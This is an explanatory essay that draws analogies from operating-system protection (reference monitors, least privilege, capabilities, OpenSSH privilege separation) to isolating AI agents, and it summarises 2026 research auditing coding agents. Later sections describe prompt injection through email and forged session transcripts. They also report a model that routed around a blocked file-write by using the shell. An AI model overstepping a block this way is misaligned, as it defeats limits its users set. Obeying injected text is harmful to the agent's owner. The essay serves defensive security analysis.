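# Process isolation, microkernels and least privilege as analogies for separating AI components

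## What is a protection boundary, and why would AI components need one?

Operating systems use process isolation, microkernels and least privilege to keep programs that share a computer from damaging or spying on one another. Process isolation gives each running program its own private memory. A microkernel reduces the amount of software that must be correct for the isolation to hold. Least privilege gives each component only the permissions its task needs. AI developers and researchers have borrowed this vocabulary. They run AI programs in sandboxes, debate which permissions those programs should have, and sometimes describe the parts of a single neural network as if they were separate programs.

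All these techniques create or strengthen a protection boundary, which separates components so that one can reach another only through a checked interface, even if it misbehaves. A component can be a whole program, an AI model that runs as a service, or one part of a neural network. Two programs that happen to leave each other's data alone are separate in practice, but they have no protection boundary between them because nothing would stop one that misbehaved.

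### One memory access

A running program, called a process, refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the hardware translates before anything reaches the memory chip. Course notes from the University of Virginia illustrate the translation with a toy machine that has 16-bit addresses. The top seven bits of an address give a page number, which picks out one of 128 blocks of memory, and the other nine bits give an offset, the position inside that 512-byte block. When a process reads a number at address 44,805, which is page 87, offset 261, the processor goes through these steps.

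1. It reads a special register that holds the location of the current process's page table, an array with one entry for each page.
2. It fetches entry 87, which contains a few flag bits and the number of a page of physical memory.
3. It compares the flags with the attempted access. The flags record whether the page exists at all, whether a program can write to it or only read it, whether it holds executable code, and whether ordinary programs can touch it.
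4. If the flags permit the access, the processor joins the physical page number (819 in the notes' example) to the unchanged offset and gets 419,589, a real location in memory. If they do not, it raises a fault, which stops the program and starts a handler in the operating system. The handler either repairs the table, so that a second attempt succeeds, or kills the program.

Real machines have longer addresses and use several levels of tables, but the check is the same. The processor does it at least once per instruction, because it has to fetch the instruction itself from memory. A small cache of recent translations keeps the checks fast.

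According to lecture notes from the University of San Francisco (2026), the hardware walks the table on every access, and the operating system builds and edits it. The process can do neither. Its address space, the private range of memory that the hardware lets it reach, is whatever the table maps. Ordinarily the table has no entry for another process's data, so no address the program issues will lead to that data. When the operating system switches to a different process, it points the register at a different table. Two processes can share a physical page only if the operating system puts that page in both tables.

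Older machines used a cruder mechanism. Stanford University course notes describe a pair of privileged registers, base and bound. The hardware checks that each address is below the bound before adding the base, and hands control to the kernel if the check fails.

Processor modes stop a program from rewriting its own page table. Ordinary programs run in user mode, in which the processor will not execute privileged instructions such as the one that changes the page-table register. It executes those instructions in kernel mode, which some manuals call supervisor mode. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privilege. According to *Operating system organization*, a chapter of the textbook for MIT's teaching system xv6, when a program in user mode attempts a privileged instruction, the processor switches to supervisor mode instead of executing it, so the kernel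 starts running.

A process that could access only its own memory could not save a file or print a line. Processes do these things through system calls. In a Linux example from University of Virginia slides (2019), a program prints "Hello, World!" by placing the number 1, which stands for "write", in one register, and the destination, the location of the text and its length in three others. It then executes a special instruction that deliberately traps into the kernel, which uses the number to look up the right routine. The program chooses the service and the arguments, and kernel code does the rest. The xv6 chapter explains that complete isolation would be too strong because processes sometimes have to interact on purpose. A useful boundary therefore needs a controlled way to cross it, and much depends on who controls the crossing.

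### What has to be right

The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. In the example, it includes the translation circuits and all software that can run in kernel mode, since any of that software could edit a page table. A monolithic kernel includes device drivers, file systems and networking, which, according to MIT lecture notes, are not isolated from one another. A microkernel keeps essentially only processes, memory and message passing, and runs the rest as ordinary processes, so a bug in a driver does less damage.

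The classic statement of what the checking part must be like came out of a practical problem. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, some with none, to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel on the problem and built them around the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorised references. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

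- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that the checked program can alter is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the operating system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be verifiable, which Anderson puts as small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it works in every case.

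The requirement that the check always run anticipates the idea of a trusted computing base, because anything that escapes the check has to be trusted. Anderson applied all three requirements to GCOS III, a commercial system of the day that ran on the Honeywell 635. The hardware had a bounds register that confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that the system was not tamperproof.

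Anderson listed the standard's limits. A reference monitor is effective only if the system has identified its users correctly, someone is guarding the building and the communication lines, and the hardware works.

### Accidents and attacks

Commercial systems in 1972 had memory protection, but they fared badly against deliberate attacks because their controls were there, in Anderson's words, "to contain accidents or errors". The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), argues against an inference people still make, that shared systems are secure because they mostly survive buggy programs. Security staff reported informally that accidental disclosure happened less often on shared computers than in the handling of paper documents, yet virtually none of those computers offered any protection against a deliberate attempt to get in.

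Fault containment and security isolation can use the same hardware, but a boundary that contains accidental faults may not stop an attacker. If one path through 100,000 instructions has a flaw, a random error will rarely trigger it, but an attacker will search for it. Anderson describes attackers sending nonsense parameters, issuing commands out of sequence, and interrupting operations at moments the designers had not considered. Similarly, a checksum catches a file scrambled by a failing disk, but not a file edited by someone who then recomputes the checksum.

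The two achievements also need different evidence. A record of crashes that stayed local is decent evidence of fault containment, but it is little evidence of resistance to attack. Even surviving a staged attack is weaker evidence of security than one might hope. Anderson reported that no known "tiger team", a group hired to break into a system, had yet failed. If one did fail, he argued, the only fair conclusion would be that "the security state of the system is unknown". He therefore wanted a mechanism small enough to analyse in full, rather than relying on patching the holes the teams found.

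### Noninterference

A reference monitor stops forbidden accesses, but one component may still be able to influence another without making any. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference, a property that rules this out. Under noninterference, changing one component's inputs changes nothing another component can observe.

Their definition treats the system as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command can change the machine's state, and each user sees some output that depends on the state. Let w be a history, that is, a sequence of pairs of a user and a command. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after the machine has run through w from its initial state. For a group of users G, let P(G, w) be the same history with every command from G struck out. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every history w and every user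 u in G′,

view(u, w) = view(u, P(G, w)).

The members of G′ see exactly what they would have seen if G had done nothing. Goguen and Meseguer note that the "users" can also be processes.

Suppose Alice and Bob share a machine whose page tables work perfectly. Alice fills the shared disk, and Bob gets an error when he tries to save a file. If Alice's commands were removed from the history, Bob's save would succeed, so Alice interferes with Bob even though neither has read or written the other's memory. If Alice can make Bob's saves fail or succeed at will, she can also signal to him, one bit at a time. Goguen and Meseguer's own example shows noninterference. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a certain file do not interfere with some user, and the file did not exist at the start, then that user will always get the answer that it does not exist, whatever others have done to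 it.

The definition is demanding because it covers every possible history. No number of successful trials can prove that a system meets it, though a single counterexample shows that the system doesn't. Components that cooperate have to influence each other, so a policy lists only the pairs that must not interfere. Goguen and Meseguer also do not assume that influence passes down a chain. A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C, as long as B passes on nothing from A.

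The formal definition also covers only what users learn through the outputs it models, and real processes can learn things in other ways. The Virginia notes on virtual memory explain that a process can time its own memory accesses to get hints about what other processes have been reading, even while the page table blocks every direct access. This leak became widely known only around 2017. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, calls the definition "elegant and natural" but adds that it may be difficult to apply to real systems. It is probably best to treat noninterference as the ideal and the reference monitor as what engineers can build.

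### From programs to AI

The same questions arise for AI systems, and stating them takes a few terms. A model is a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights that training has adjusted to turn inputs into useful outputs. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one. The context is the sequence of tokens the model uses to produce the next one, with instructions, conversation and documents all in the same stream. A tool is a function, such as searching the web or deleting a file, that ordinary software carries out when the model's output calls for it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that the result of each action enters the context for the next step. Prompt injection occurs when text in the data a model reads makes the model act on that text as an instruction.

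Suppose an agent sorts a person's email and can also send messages. A stranger sends that person an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The owner's instructions and the stranger's reach the model as tokens in one context, and the model may act on both. The stranger can then choose what the agent does with the owner's permissions, even though nobody who built or runs the agent meant any harm and the software may have no bug in the ordinary sense. This is an attack, known as prompt injection, so a low rate of accidental mistakes is not reassuring. Anderson had already insisted that the check cover any program that runs on a user's behalf, whether or not the user wrote it, which includes an email agent. Training might also leave a model with tendencies that its developers did not intend and have not noticed, and a boundary that holds regardless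 of what the model does would limit the damage from those as well.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a more ambitious reason to care about separation. It objects to the usual picture of very advanced AI as a single mind-like agent pursuing its goals, and proposes "comprehensive AI services" instead. General intelligence would belong to a large and growing collection of services that perform tasks, including the task of developing new services. Agents would be one class of product among others. For example, a translation service takes in a text and returns a text, and it could become superhumanly good at this without acquiring any wider role in the world.

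Drexler's argument relies heavily on boundaries. He accepts that the inner workings of trained networks may stay opaque, but holds that restricting the resources and information that cross a service's boundary still constrains what the service can do. An operating system limits a process in much the same way, without having to understand its code. Drexler claims only that services make the problem of control easier, not that they solve it, and he lists many remaining risks. But a service is defined by what a component is for, while a boundary limits what it can reach. The same translator could run with no network access, or with access to the owner's password file. Dividing a system into services suggests where boundaries might sensibly go, but a separate mechanism has to enforce them.

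In a mixture of experts, a learned router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. This resembles Drexler's arrangement of specialized services, but the resemblance may be shallow. If each expert were a bounded service, developers could inspect it, restrict it or remove it. However, training shapes the router and the experts together, and the experts add their results to a running vector that later parts of the network also read. Drexler headed one passage "Structure arises from composing components, not partitioning unitary systems", and the experts in a single network look more like a partition.

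A useful test of any proposed separation is who enforces it and whether it holds if the component does not cooperate. Labels such as "service", "module" and "sandbox" will not settle cases like this. The processor and the kernel enforce the separation between two processes, and it holds against a hostile program, barring kernel bugs and timing leaks. Suppose the email agent's context contains the sentence "do not open the folder named Private". Only the model's tendency to follow that sentence enforces it, and a prompt injection subverts that tendency. If the agent instead runs under an operating-system account with no permission to read the folder, the kernel refuses every attempt, whatever text the model has read. The answer is much less clear for an expert inside a network, since the nearest thing to an enforcer is the router, another trained part of the same network.

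## How do least privilege and capabilities limit what a component can do?

A useful process has to reach some things outside its own memory, so the damage it can do if it misbehaves depends on which requests the kernel allows. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) stated least privilege as a rule that every program and every user should have only the access needed for the job, and most later work starts from their version. A program that prints documents, for example, needs access to the printer and the document but not to the owner's other files.

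Least privilege limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. It also narrows an investigation when someone misuses a permission, because fewer programs could have been responsible. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles, several of which support it. Fail-safe defaults give a program no access unless someone has granted it. If someone forgets to grant a permission, the system refuses access and a user will notice and report it, whereas a missing entry in a list of prohibitions leaves a hole that nobody may notice. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, as Anderson's reference monitor does. Separation of privilege requires two independent keys for a sensitive action, so one compromised program cannot carry it out alone. Least common mechanism minimizes the machinery that users share, because anything shared may carry information between them.

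### The access matrix

The grid Anderson described is called the access matrix, a term from Butler Lampson's 1971 paper *Protection*. Its rows are the subjects, which are users and programs, and its columns are the resources, which are files and devices. Least privilege amounts to leaving as many cells empty as possible.

Suppose ten components run on a machine with 50 resources, such as files, devices and network destinations, and each component needs three of them. If every component can use everything, the access matrix has 500 filled cells, 470 of them unnecessary. Administrators often do somewhat better by giving permissions to a user account. But if all ten components share one account, even one limited to the resources they need between them, each component can still use up to 30 resources.

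| How permissions are set | Pairs granted | Resources exposed if one component is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Every component can use everything | 10 × 50 = 500 | 50 |
| One shared account, trimmed to the joint needs of all ten | up to 10 × 30 = 300 | up to 30 |
| Each component has only its own three | 10 × 3 = 30 | 3 |

The count gives every resource equal weight, but a component with access to only three resources can still do serious damage if one of them is the password database. The count also includes only direct access. A compromised component might get a second component to use the second's permissions on the attacker's behalf, and whether that works depends on how the system stores the matrix.

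A system can store an access matrix by column, with one list per resource, or by row, with one list per subject. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives an example in which Alice can read the password file and write to a file called foo, and Carol can do both and also read the message of the day. Storing the matrix by column produces access-control lists. The list for foo records that Alice and Carol can write to it, and the system checks this list when either of them tries. Storing the matrix by row gives Alice a list with one entry for reading the password file and one for writing to foo. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed such per-subject lists in 1966 and called the entries capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants stated rights to it. The term does not refer here to an AI model's skills.

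A Unix file descriptor is close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the permissions and returns a small number, an index into a table that the kernel keeps for that process. The program uses this number for all later reads and writes. Making up other numbers gives it no new access, because the kernel looks them up only in that process's table.

### The confused deputy

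*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The system kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX, and a user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about the language features people used in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare's staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

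A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file with that name for writing. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler is a deputy because it acts for others with authority they have given it. It had the user's authority, because the user had started it, and the authority of the licence. It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file consisted only of a name, so the compiler could not indicate which authority applied.

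Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could reject the name of the billing file, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. That would have blocked the attack, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

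A more precise access-control list would have helped only partly. If the staff had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. The list would show that the compiler can write to that file, but not on whose behalf. So a component with the minimum set of permissions can still misuse one of them for somebody else.

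In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the destination. The compiler uses the first capability to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output. The attack fails because the user has no capability for the billing file and can't direct debugging output there just by naming it.

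Miller and colleagues trace this kind of error partly to ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. In Unix, for example, a program opens a file by name, and the kernel decides whether to allow it by checking the account the program runs under. Removing ambient authority is not quite enough, because a program that tried each of its keys until the file opened would repeat the compiler's mistake. The mistake disappears if every reference to a resource carries the authority to use it, because nobody can then direct a deputy to something they have no right to use themselves.

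If each of the ten components accepts requests that name a resource and acts on them with its own permissions, an attacker who controls one component can name the other 27 resources in requests to the components that hold them. The attacker may then reach up to 30 resources, even though the matrix shows only three for the compromised component. If requests must carry capabilities instead of names, the attacker can pass on only the three capabilities that component holds. The other components will still do their ordinary work for the compromised component, which may itself be harmful.

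An email agent that receives a stranger's instructions is in much the same position as the compiler. Capabilities would keep the stranger from directing the agent to a file just by knowing the file's name. But the agent's model could still misuse a capability it holds for its owner. Hardy's solution relies on the compiler, an ordinary program, to use each capability for its intended purpose, and a model that reads hostile text may not do so reliably.

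### Passing authority on and taking it back

The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use an object. The ticket image raises the worry that if holders can copy their tickets for anyone, nobody can control who gets access and nobody can revoke it. Miller and colleagues found both objections repeated in twenty years of research papers, and reply that almost no real capability systems work like tickets.

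In object-capability systems, a program can send messages only to things for which it holds a capability, and capabilities travel only in messages. If Alice, Bob and Carol are programs, Alice needs capabilities for both Bob and Carol to give Bob access to Carol, which is called delegation. A transfer therefore cannot connect two programs that had no path between them before, so an untrusted program cannot receive access if it is unconnected to the programs that have it.

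In 1984, W. E. Boebert made an influential argument that capabilities alone could not enforce a military security rule. Under the rule, a program cleared for secrets can read unclassified files but must not write to them, since it could leak secrets that way. Suppose Alice is unclassified, Bob is cleared for secrets, and Alice has a capability to write to an unclassified file. She stores a copy of the capability in that file. Bob can read the file, so he can take the capability and use it to write secrets where Alice will find them.

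Boebert's attack works on any system that cannot tell a transfer of data from a transfer of capabilities, such as one where programs can store capabilities wherever they can store text. According to Miller and colleagues, the kernel or programming language in most capability systems keeps data and capabilities apart, with separate permissions for copying each. Bob can then read the text in the unclassified file but cannot load a capability from it. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that such a system can enforce confinement.

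Miller and colleagues concede that nobody can remove a capability from another program's list. If Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol that she can later revoke, she must first create two small objects, F and R. F passes every message to R, and R passes it to Carol. Alice gives F to Bob and keeps R. When she tells R to stop, F becomes useless to Bob and to anyone he has shared it with. David Redell described this method in 1974.

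Forwarders also allow attenuation, which means delegating less access than one has. A forwarder that passes on requests to read and drops requests to write turns full access into read-only access. Forwarding takes extra time, although KeyKOS, the capability-based operating system that Hardy worked on, and the later system EROS both cache the result. The need to plan ahead seems a more serious limitation, because Alice cannot insert a forwarder after she has given Bob the direct capability for Carol.

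Miller and colleagues argue that the choice between access-control lists and capabilities matters in a system that changes, even though both record the same matrix at any one moment. Someone has to keep the subjects named in an access-control list up to date, so systems that use lists tend to assign permissions to user accounts, which change rarely, rather than to individual running programs. The second row of the table shows the drawback. A capability system can treat each running copy of a program as a separate subject, and a program that starts another can give it a small part of its own authority.

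The paper argues for capabilities, and one of its authors built EROS. It acknowledges that some of the differences it describes come from how existing systems are built, not from the idea of a list. Lists also have a practical advantage, since the owner of a file can see in one place who has access to it, whereas in a capability system that information is spread among the holders. The "POSIX capabilities" found in some Unix systems are a different thing, a fixed set of broad permissions, one of which lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine.

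### Splitting OpenSSH

Programmers can also apply least privilege to existing software on an ordinary operating system. OpenSSH, for example, lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs the rights of the superuser, the Unix account with full control of the machine, for a few tasks such as checking passwords. Originally, the process that handled each connection kept those rights throughout, so a bug almost anywhere in it could give an attacker that control.

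*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting that process in two. An unprivileged child process handles the network traffic, including packet parsing, decompression and most of the encryption. Before login, it runs under an otherwise unused account, with an empty, read-only directory in place of the file system. A privileged process, called the monitor, does only what the child cannot.

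The interface between the two matters a great deal because an attacker who takes over the child can send the monitor anything. When the server has to prove its identity, the child sends data to the monitor and gets back a signature, but never the secret key. When a user enters a password, the monitor checks it and keeps the result, so a compromised child cannot fake a successful login. At the start of a connection, the monitor accepts only two kinds of request, each only once, and it shuts down if the child sends a request that the current stage does not allow. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with only the user's permissions. If this child needs a terminal, the monitor opens one and sends it the file descriptor, which delegates access to that single resource.

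After privilege separation, about 17,600 of the roughly 26,000 lines of code that Provos and colleagues counted, or 68%, ran without special privileges. The change modified about 2% of OpenSSH's existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. Logging in took 0.777 seconds on their test laptop, compared with 0.775 before.

They then examined five bugs that could give an attacker superuser rights. Attackers could exploit three of them without logging in: an integer overflow in code that processes network packets, a memory error in the zlib compression library, and a flaw in challenge-response authentication. The other two, in code for channels and for passing Kerberos login tickets, required a login. All five bugs are in the unprivileged code, so exploiting any of the first three gives the attacker control of a process with almost no access, and exploiting either of the other two gives users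 only the rights they already have.

Provos and colleagues reached these conclusions by analysing where each bug lies, and they assume the kernel's interface is secure. Still, some of the bugs were unknown when they built the split, which makes the result more convincing than if they had designed it around known bugs. Their estimate that the split would contain two thirds of future bugs is weaker because it assumes errors are spread evenly through the code.

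OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory, according to its documentation. The separation does not protect against bugs on the privileged side. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* describes a 2024 flaw that let a stranger take full control of many Linux machines without logging in. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the flaw was exploitable because the server's privileged code runs with full rights and no sandbox. Qualys calls the flaw the first of its kind in OpenSSH in nearly two decades. The long gap is consistent with the separation having worked, although more careful programming may explain part of it.

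### Capabilities in hardware

Even when processes are isolated from each other, all the code inside a process shares one address space, so a bug in OpenSSH's compression library can still corrupt anything else in the same child process. CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and SRI International, addresses this by turning individual memory references into capabilities.

In an ordinary program, a reference to memory is just a number. A CHERI reference has 128 bits, according to an explanation by the developer Brooks Davis reproduced in OSnews' *CheriBSD*. Half hold the address, and the other half hold the limits of the memory range and the permissions in compressed form. The processor keeps a tag for each reference in separate storage that programs cannot manipulate directly. If an ordinary instruction modifies the reference, or a capability instruction would increase the access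 it grants, the processor clears the tag and the reference stops working. A program can therefore give a decompression routine a reference to one 4,096-byte buffer, and the routine cannot use it to write past the end. This hardware attenuation applies to memory, and the operating system still decides which files a program can open.

In 2026, few products use CHERI. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) describes adoption as growing but still mostly limited to evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system, offers about 10,000 packages built for memory safety, but little hardware can run it.

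Chips for small devices seem closest to ordinary use. CHERIoT (2025), a version of CHERI for such devices, reached its 1.0 release in November 2025. The first ICENI chips, from the British company SCI Semiconductor, were then on their way back from the factory. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported in September that the company had made its first devices and received orders worth more than £2 million. For larger processors, the University of Cambridge reports that RISC-V International, which maintains an open design standard for processors, is standardising a CHERI extension. Orensanz Martinez (2026) presented CHERI-Mocha, an open 64-bit prototype in development until 2028.

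### From software objects to services

Work on capabilities is also part of the background to Drexler's AI services. In 1988, Drexler and Mark Miller, who later co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, published three papers on agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. They imagined software made of many objects that own processor time and storage, sell services to one another and compete on price. Such a market needs enforced boundaries, because an object that could read another's private data or use its storage without permission would have no reason to pay. Miller and Drexler therefore made encapsulation, which hides an object's internal data behind a fixed interface, part of the system's foundation. The services in Drexler's 2019 proposal are arranged similarly, but some of them are trained models.

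## Which operating-system protections do AI agents already have?

Drexler and Miller's market of software objects was only a proposal, but AI agents now work with real files and accounts, so researchers can look for enforced boundaries in running products. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI edits files, runs commands, starts other agents in parallel, loads extensions and keeps notes between sessions. An operating system does much the same for ordinary programs. The harness is the ordinary software between the model and these resources, and it assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. A check must be in the harness or the operating system beneath it to hold regardless of what the model does.

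In 2026, two groups of security researchers compared agents with operating systems in detail. The groups give similar advice but disagree about which part of an agent corresponds to the kernel.

### Which part is the kernel?

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. People click on phishing links and install malware, so kernels are designed to protect everyone else's files without relying on users' good judgement. Pirch and colleagues want harnesses not to rely on the model's judgement either, because an attacker can get a model to produce almost any output.

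*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and its context as the processor, and the surrounding agent as the operating system. By the paper's definition, an agent is an operating system if it shares the computer's resources among several activities, lets programs reach those resources only through an interface it controls, and keeps information between sessions. A chatbot meets none of these conditions, a program that calls tools but remembers nothing meets only the second, and a modern coding agent meets all three.

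In the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's earlier "LLM OS" metaphor, the model is the kernel. Li and colleagues describe the metaphor as assigning roles without addressing which protections an agent has.

| Mapping | Model | Context | Tools | What must work for protection to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirch and colleagues | Untrusted user | Memory | System calls | The harness and the computer beneath it |
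| Li and colleagues | Processor | Part of the processor | System calls | The harness and the computer beneath it |
| Karpathy's "LLM OS" | Kernel | Main memory | Peripherals | The model as well |

The choice determines what belongs to the trusted computing base. If the model is the kernel, every guarantee depends on the model's behaviour. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a poor foundation. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows. Nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy, and attackers can use automated search to find harmless-looking inputs that change its decision. The paper suggests that provable defences may be impossible on such a base.

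The comparison between a model and a processor is imperfect. A real processor belongs to the trusted computing base and checks the page table on every memory access. A model resembles a processor in that it may act on whatever instructions reach it, but it has nothing like user mode or page-table flags. Li and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as untrusted, and they trust much the same parts as Pirch and colleagues do. The two groups differ more in method. Pirch and colleagues ask what role each part of an agent plays, whereas Li and colleagues start from a list of operating-system mechanisms and ask whether agents have them. Working from such a list can reveal gaps that nobody has yet attacked, such as the lack of a trustworthy clock.

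Karpathy's picture does describe one feature of today's agents quite well. According to Li and colleagues, whatever the model outputs runs by default with the full authority of the user's account, whether the model was following the user, a web page or a downloaded extension. Their title refers to ring 0, the most privileged mode on common processors. Pirch and colleagues also find that in many of the agents they study, the model, the tools and the code that controls file access all belong to one trust domain. So calling the harness the kernel describes how agents should work, but many don't yet work that way.

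### Counting the mechanisms

Li and colleagues sorted 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks into 19 subsystems, such as processes, memory, files, networking and time. For each mechanism, they looked for a counterpart in the documentation and source code of five agents and in research published since 2022.

They found 11 mechanisms that are isomorphic, meaning they work in essentially the same way, so existing defences carry over. Another 26 are degraded, meaning the function exists but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids. They found no counterpart for 65 mechanisms, or 56%, which they call missing. The remaining 14 are mutated, meaning they exist but behave differently. For example, an agent that resumes a session restores its text but not the programs that were running.

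These four numbers already add up to 116, so the nine "novel" verdicts that Li and colleagues also report are not additional mechanisms. In their full table, each is a second label on a mechanism already marked missing (six), mutated (two) or degraded (one). They define novel as having no operating-system analogue, which is a little odd because the nine mechanisms, including the privilege ring, came from operating-system textbooks. The label seems to mean that the agent's version of the mechanism raises a new problem. Tokens are the clearest case, because they are both computing time and money, so an attacker who makes an agent waste them also runs up a bill.

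Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections: separate address spaces, virtual machines, sandboxes, and hooks, which let ordinary code intercept a tool call. All four act at the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on. The host's kernel provides the address spaces, but they don't fully isolate processes. In the experiments, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, and programs often keep passwords and access keys in these variables.

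The total of 65 gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary, and it includes some gaps twice. For example, control groups, a Linux feature that caps how much memory or processor time a set of programs can use, are listed as missing under both isolation and resource accounting. A missing mechanism also doesn't necessarily leave the computer exposed. An administrator can run the whole agent in a container with a memory limit, but Li and colleagues would still count the limit as missing because it doesn't separate the agent's tasks from one another.

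### Thirteen experiments

Documentation often leaves it unclear whether code enforces a limit or the prompt only asks the model to respect it. Li and colleagues therefore tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all running the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. Each run started in a fresh container with no internet access, and the researchers judged the result from the container's state because a tool's own report could be wrong.

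In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls directly. These runs show whether the harness blocks an action even when the model does not cooperate. In other runs, the model chose what to do, usually with five runs per condition.

In scripted runs, most of the tools overwrote changes that someone else had made to a file since the agent last read it. Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool checked for such changes. In 99 valid runs with the real model, no change was lost, because the model reread the file or added to the end of it. Someone who watched only those runs would conclude that the products have a safeguard. Anderson's point about accidents and attacks applies here too.

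Several experiments tested where a boundary is enforced. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but a command run through the shell could write to the same place. When the real model was given the task, it used the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. No attacker was involved; the model found another way to do what it had been asked. Similarly, the web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the network destination, but the shell did not.

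This result depends on the permissive mode. In the stricter modes, both products kept writes inside the project folder. Codex CLI uses a sandbox that the host's kernel enforces, and Claude Code asks the user for approval. The evidence supports the claim that checks in individual tools are weak, but not that every boundary in these products fails.

Other experiments found that notes an agent writes in one session load as instructions in the next. When a session resumes, all three products also accept a forged entry in the saved transcript as the user's own words, if it has the right format. An attacker would need write access to the user's files to exploit this, and Li and colleagues have told the vendors. Permissions were better protected, because a resumed session did not inherit the earlier permission mode.

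The clock was safer than the researchers had expected. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the model checked the computer's clock. But the model accepted a false time in all 15 runs where a tool gave it one.

The remaining experiments tested what tasks and sub-agents can do and how well the user can control them. In Claude Code, for example, the command to stop a background task reported success while the underlying process kept running.

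Of the 25 verdicts, 16 matched the analysis of the documentation and seven became more precise. Li and colleagues changed the other two, on the stable identity of a process and the authentication of a message's sender, from missing to degraded because every product supplied some handle or label.

They argue that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, but the margin is thin. Of the 13 tested mechanisms first judged missing, two changed. At that rate, about eight of the 54 untested missing verdicts would also change, leaving 57 mechanisms missing, just under half. However, they mostly tested cases that the documentation could not settle, so the untested verdicts are probably more reliable.

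The main limitation is that 84 of the 116 verdicts are analytic, meaning they rest on the researchers' reading of designs and documents. The experiments cover only three products and one model, in particular versions and without the interactive interface. Even when all five runs gave the same result, the true rate could be as low as 57%. Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor, so they leave out its own weaknesses, including its failure to separate instructions from data, which makes prompt injection possible.

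### Auditing the defences

Li and colleagues also graded existing defences by Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Marking untrusted text in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
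| Capability layer that limits tool use | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule in the prompt fails as a protection because the model may not follow it, hostile text in the same context can override it, and nobody can predict what a neural network will do with it. Better wording would not fix these problems, because they come from the design. Such rules may still make accidents rarer, and Li and colleagues accept that they improve usability.

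The passing grades are somewhat generous. "Verifiable" here means someone can check the policy in advance, whereas Anderson wanted the whole mechanism to be small enough to analyze completely. A sandbox enforced by a Linux kernel depends on much more code than GCOS III, which he judged far too big, so it would probably fail his original test.

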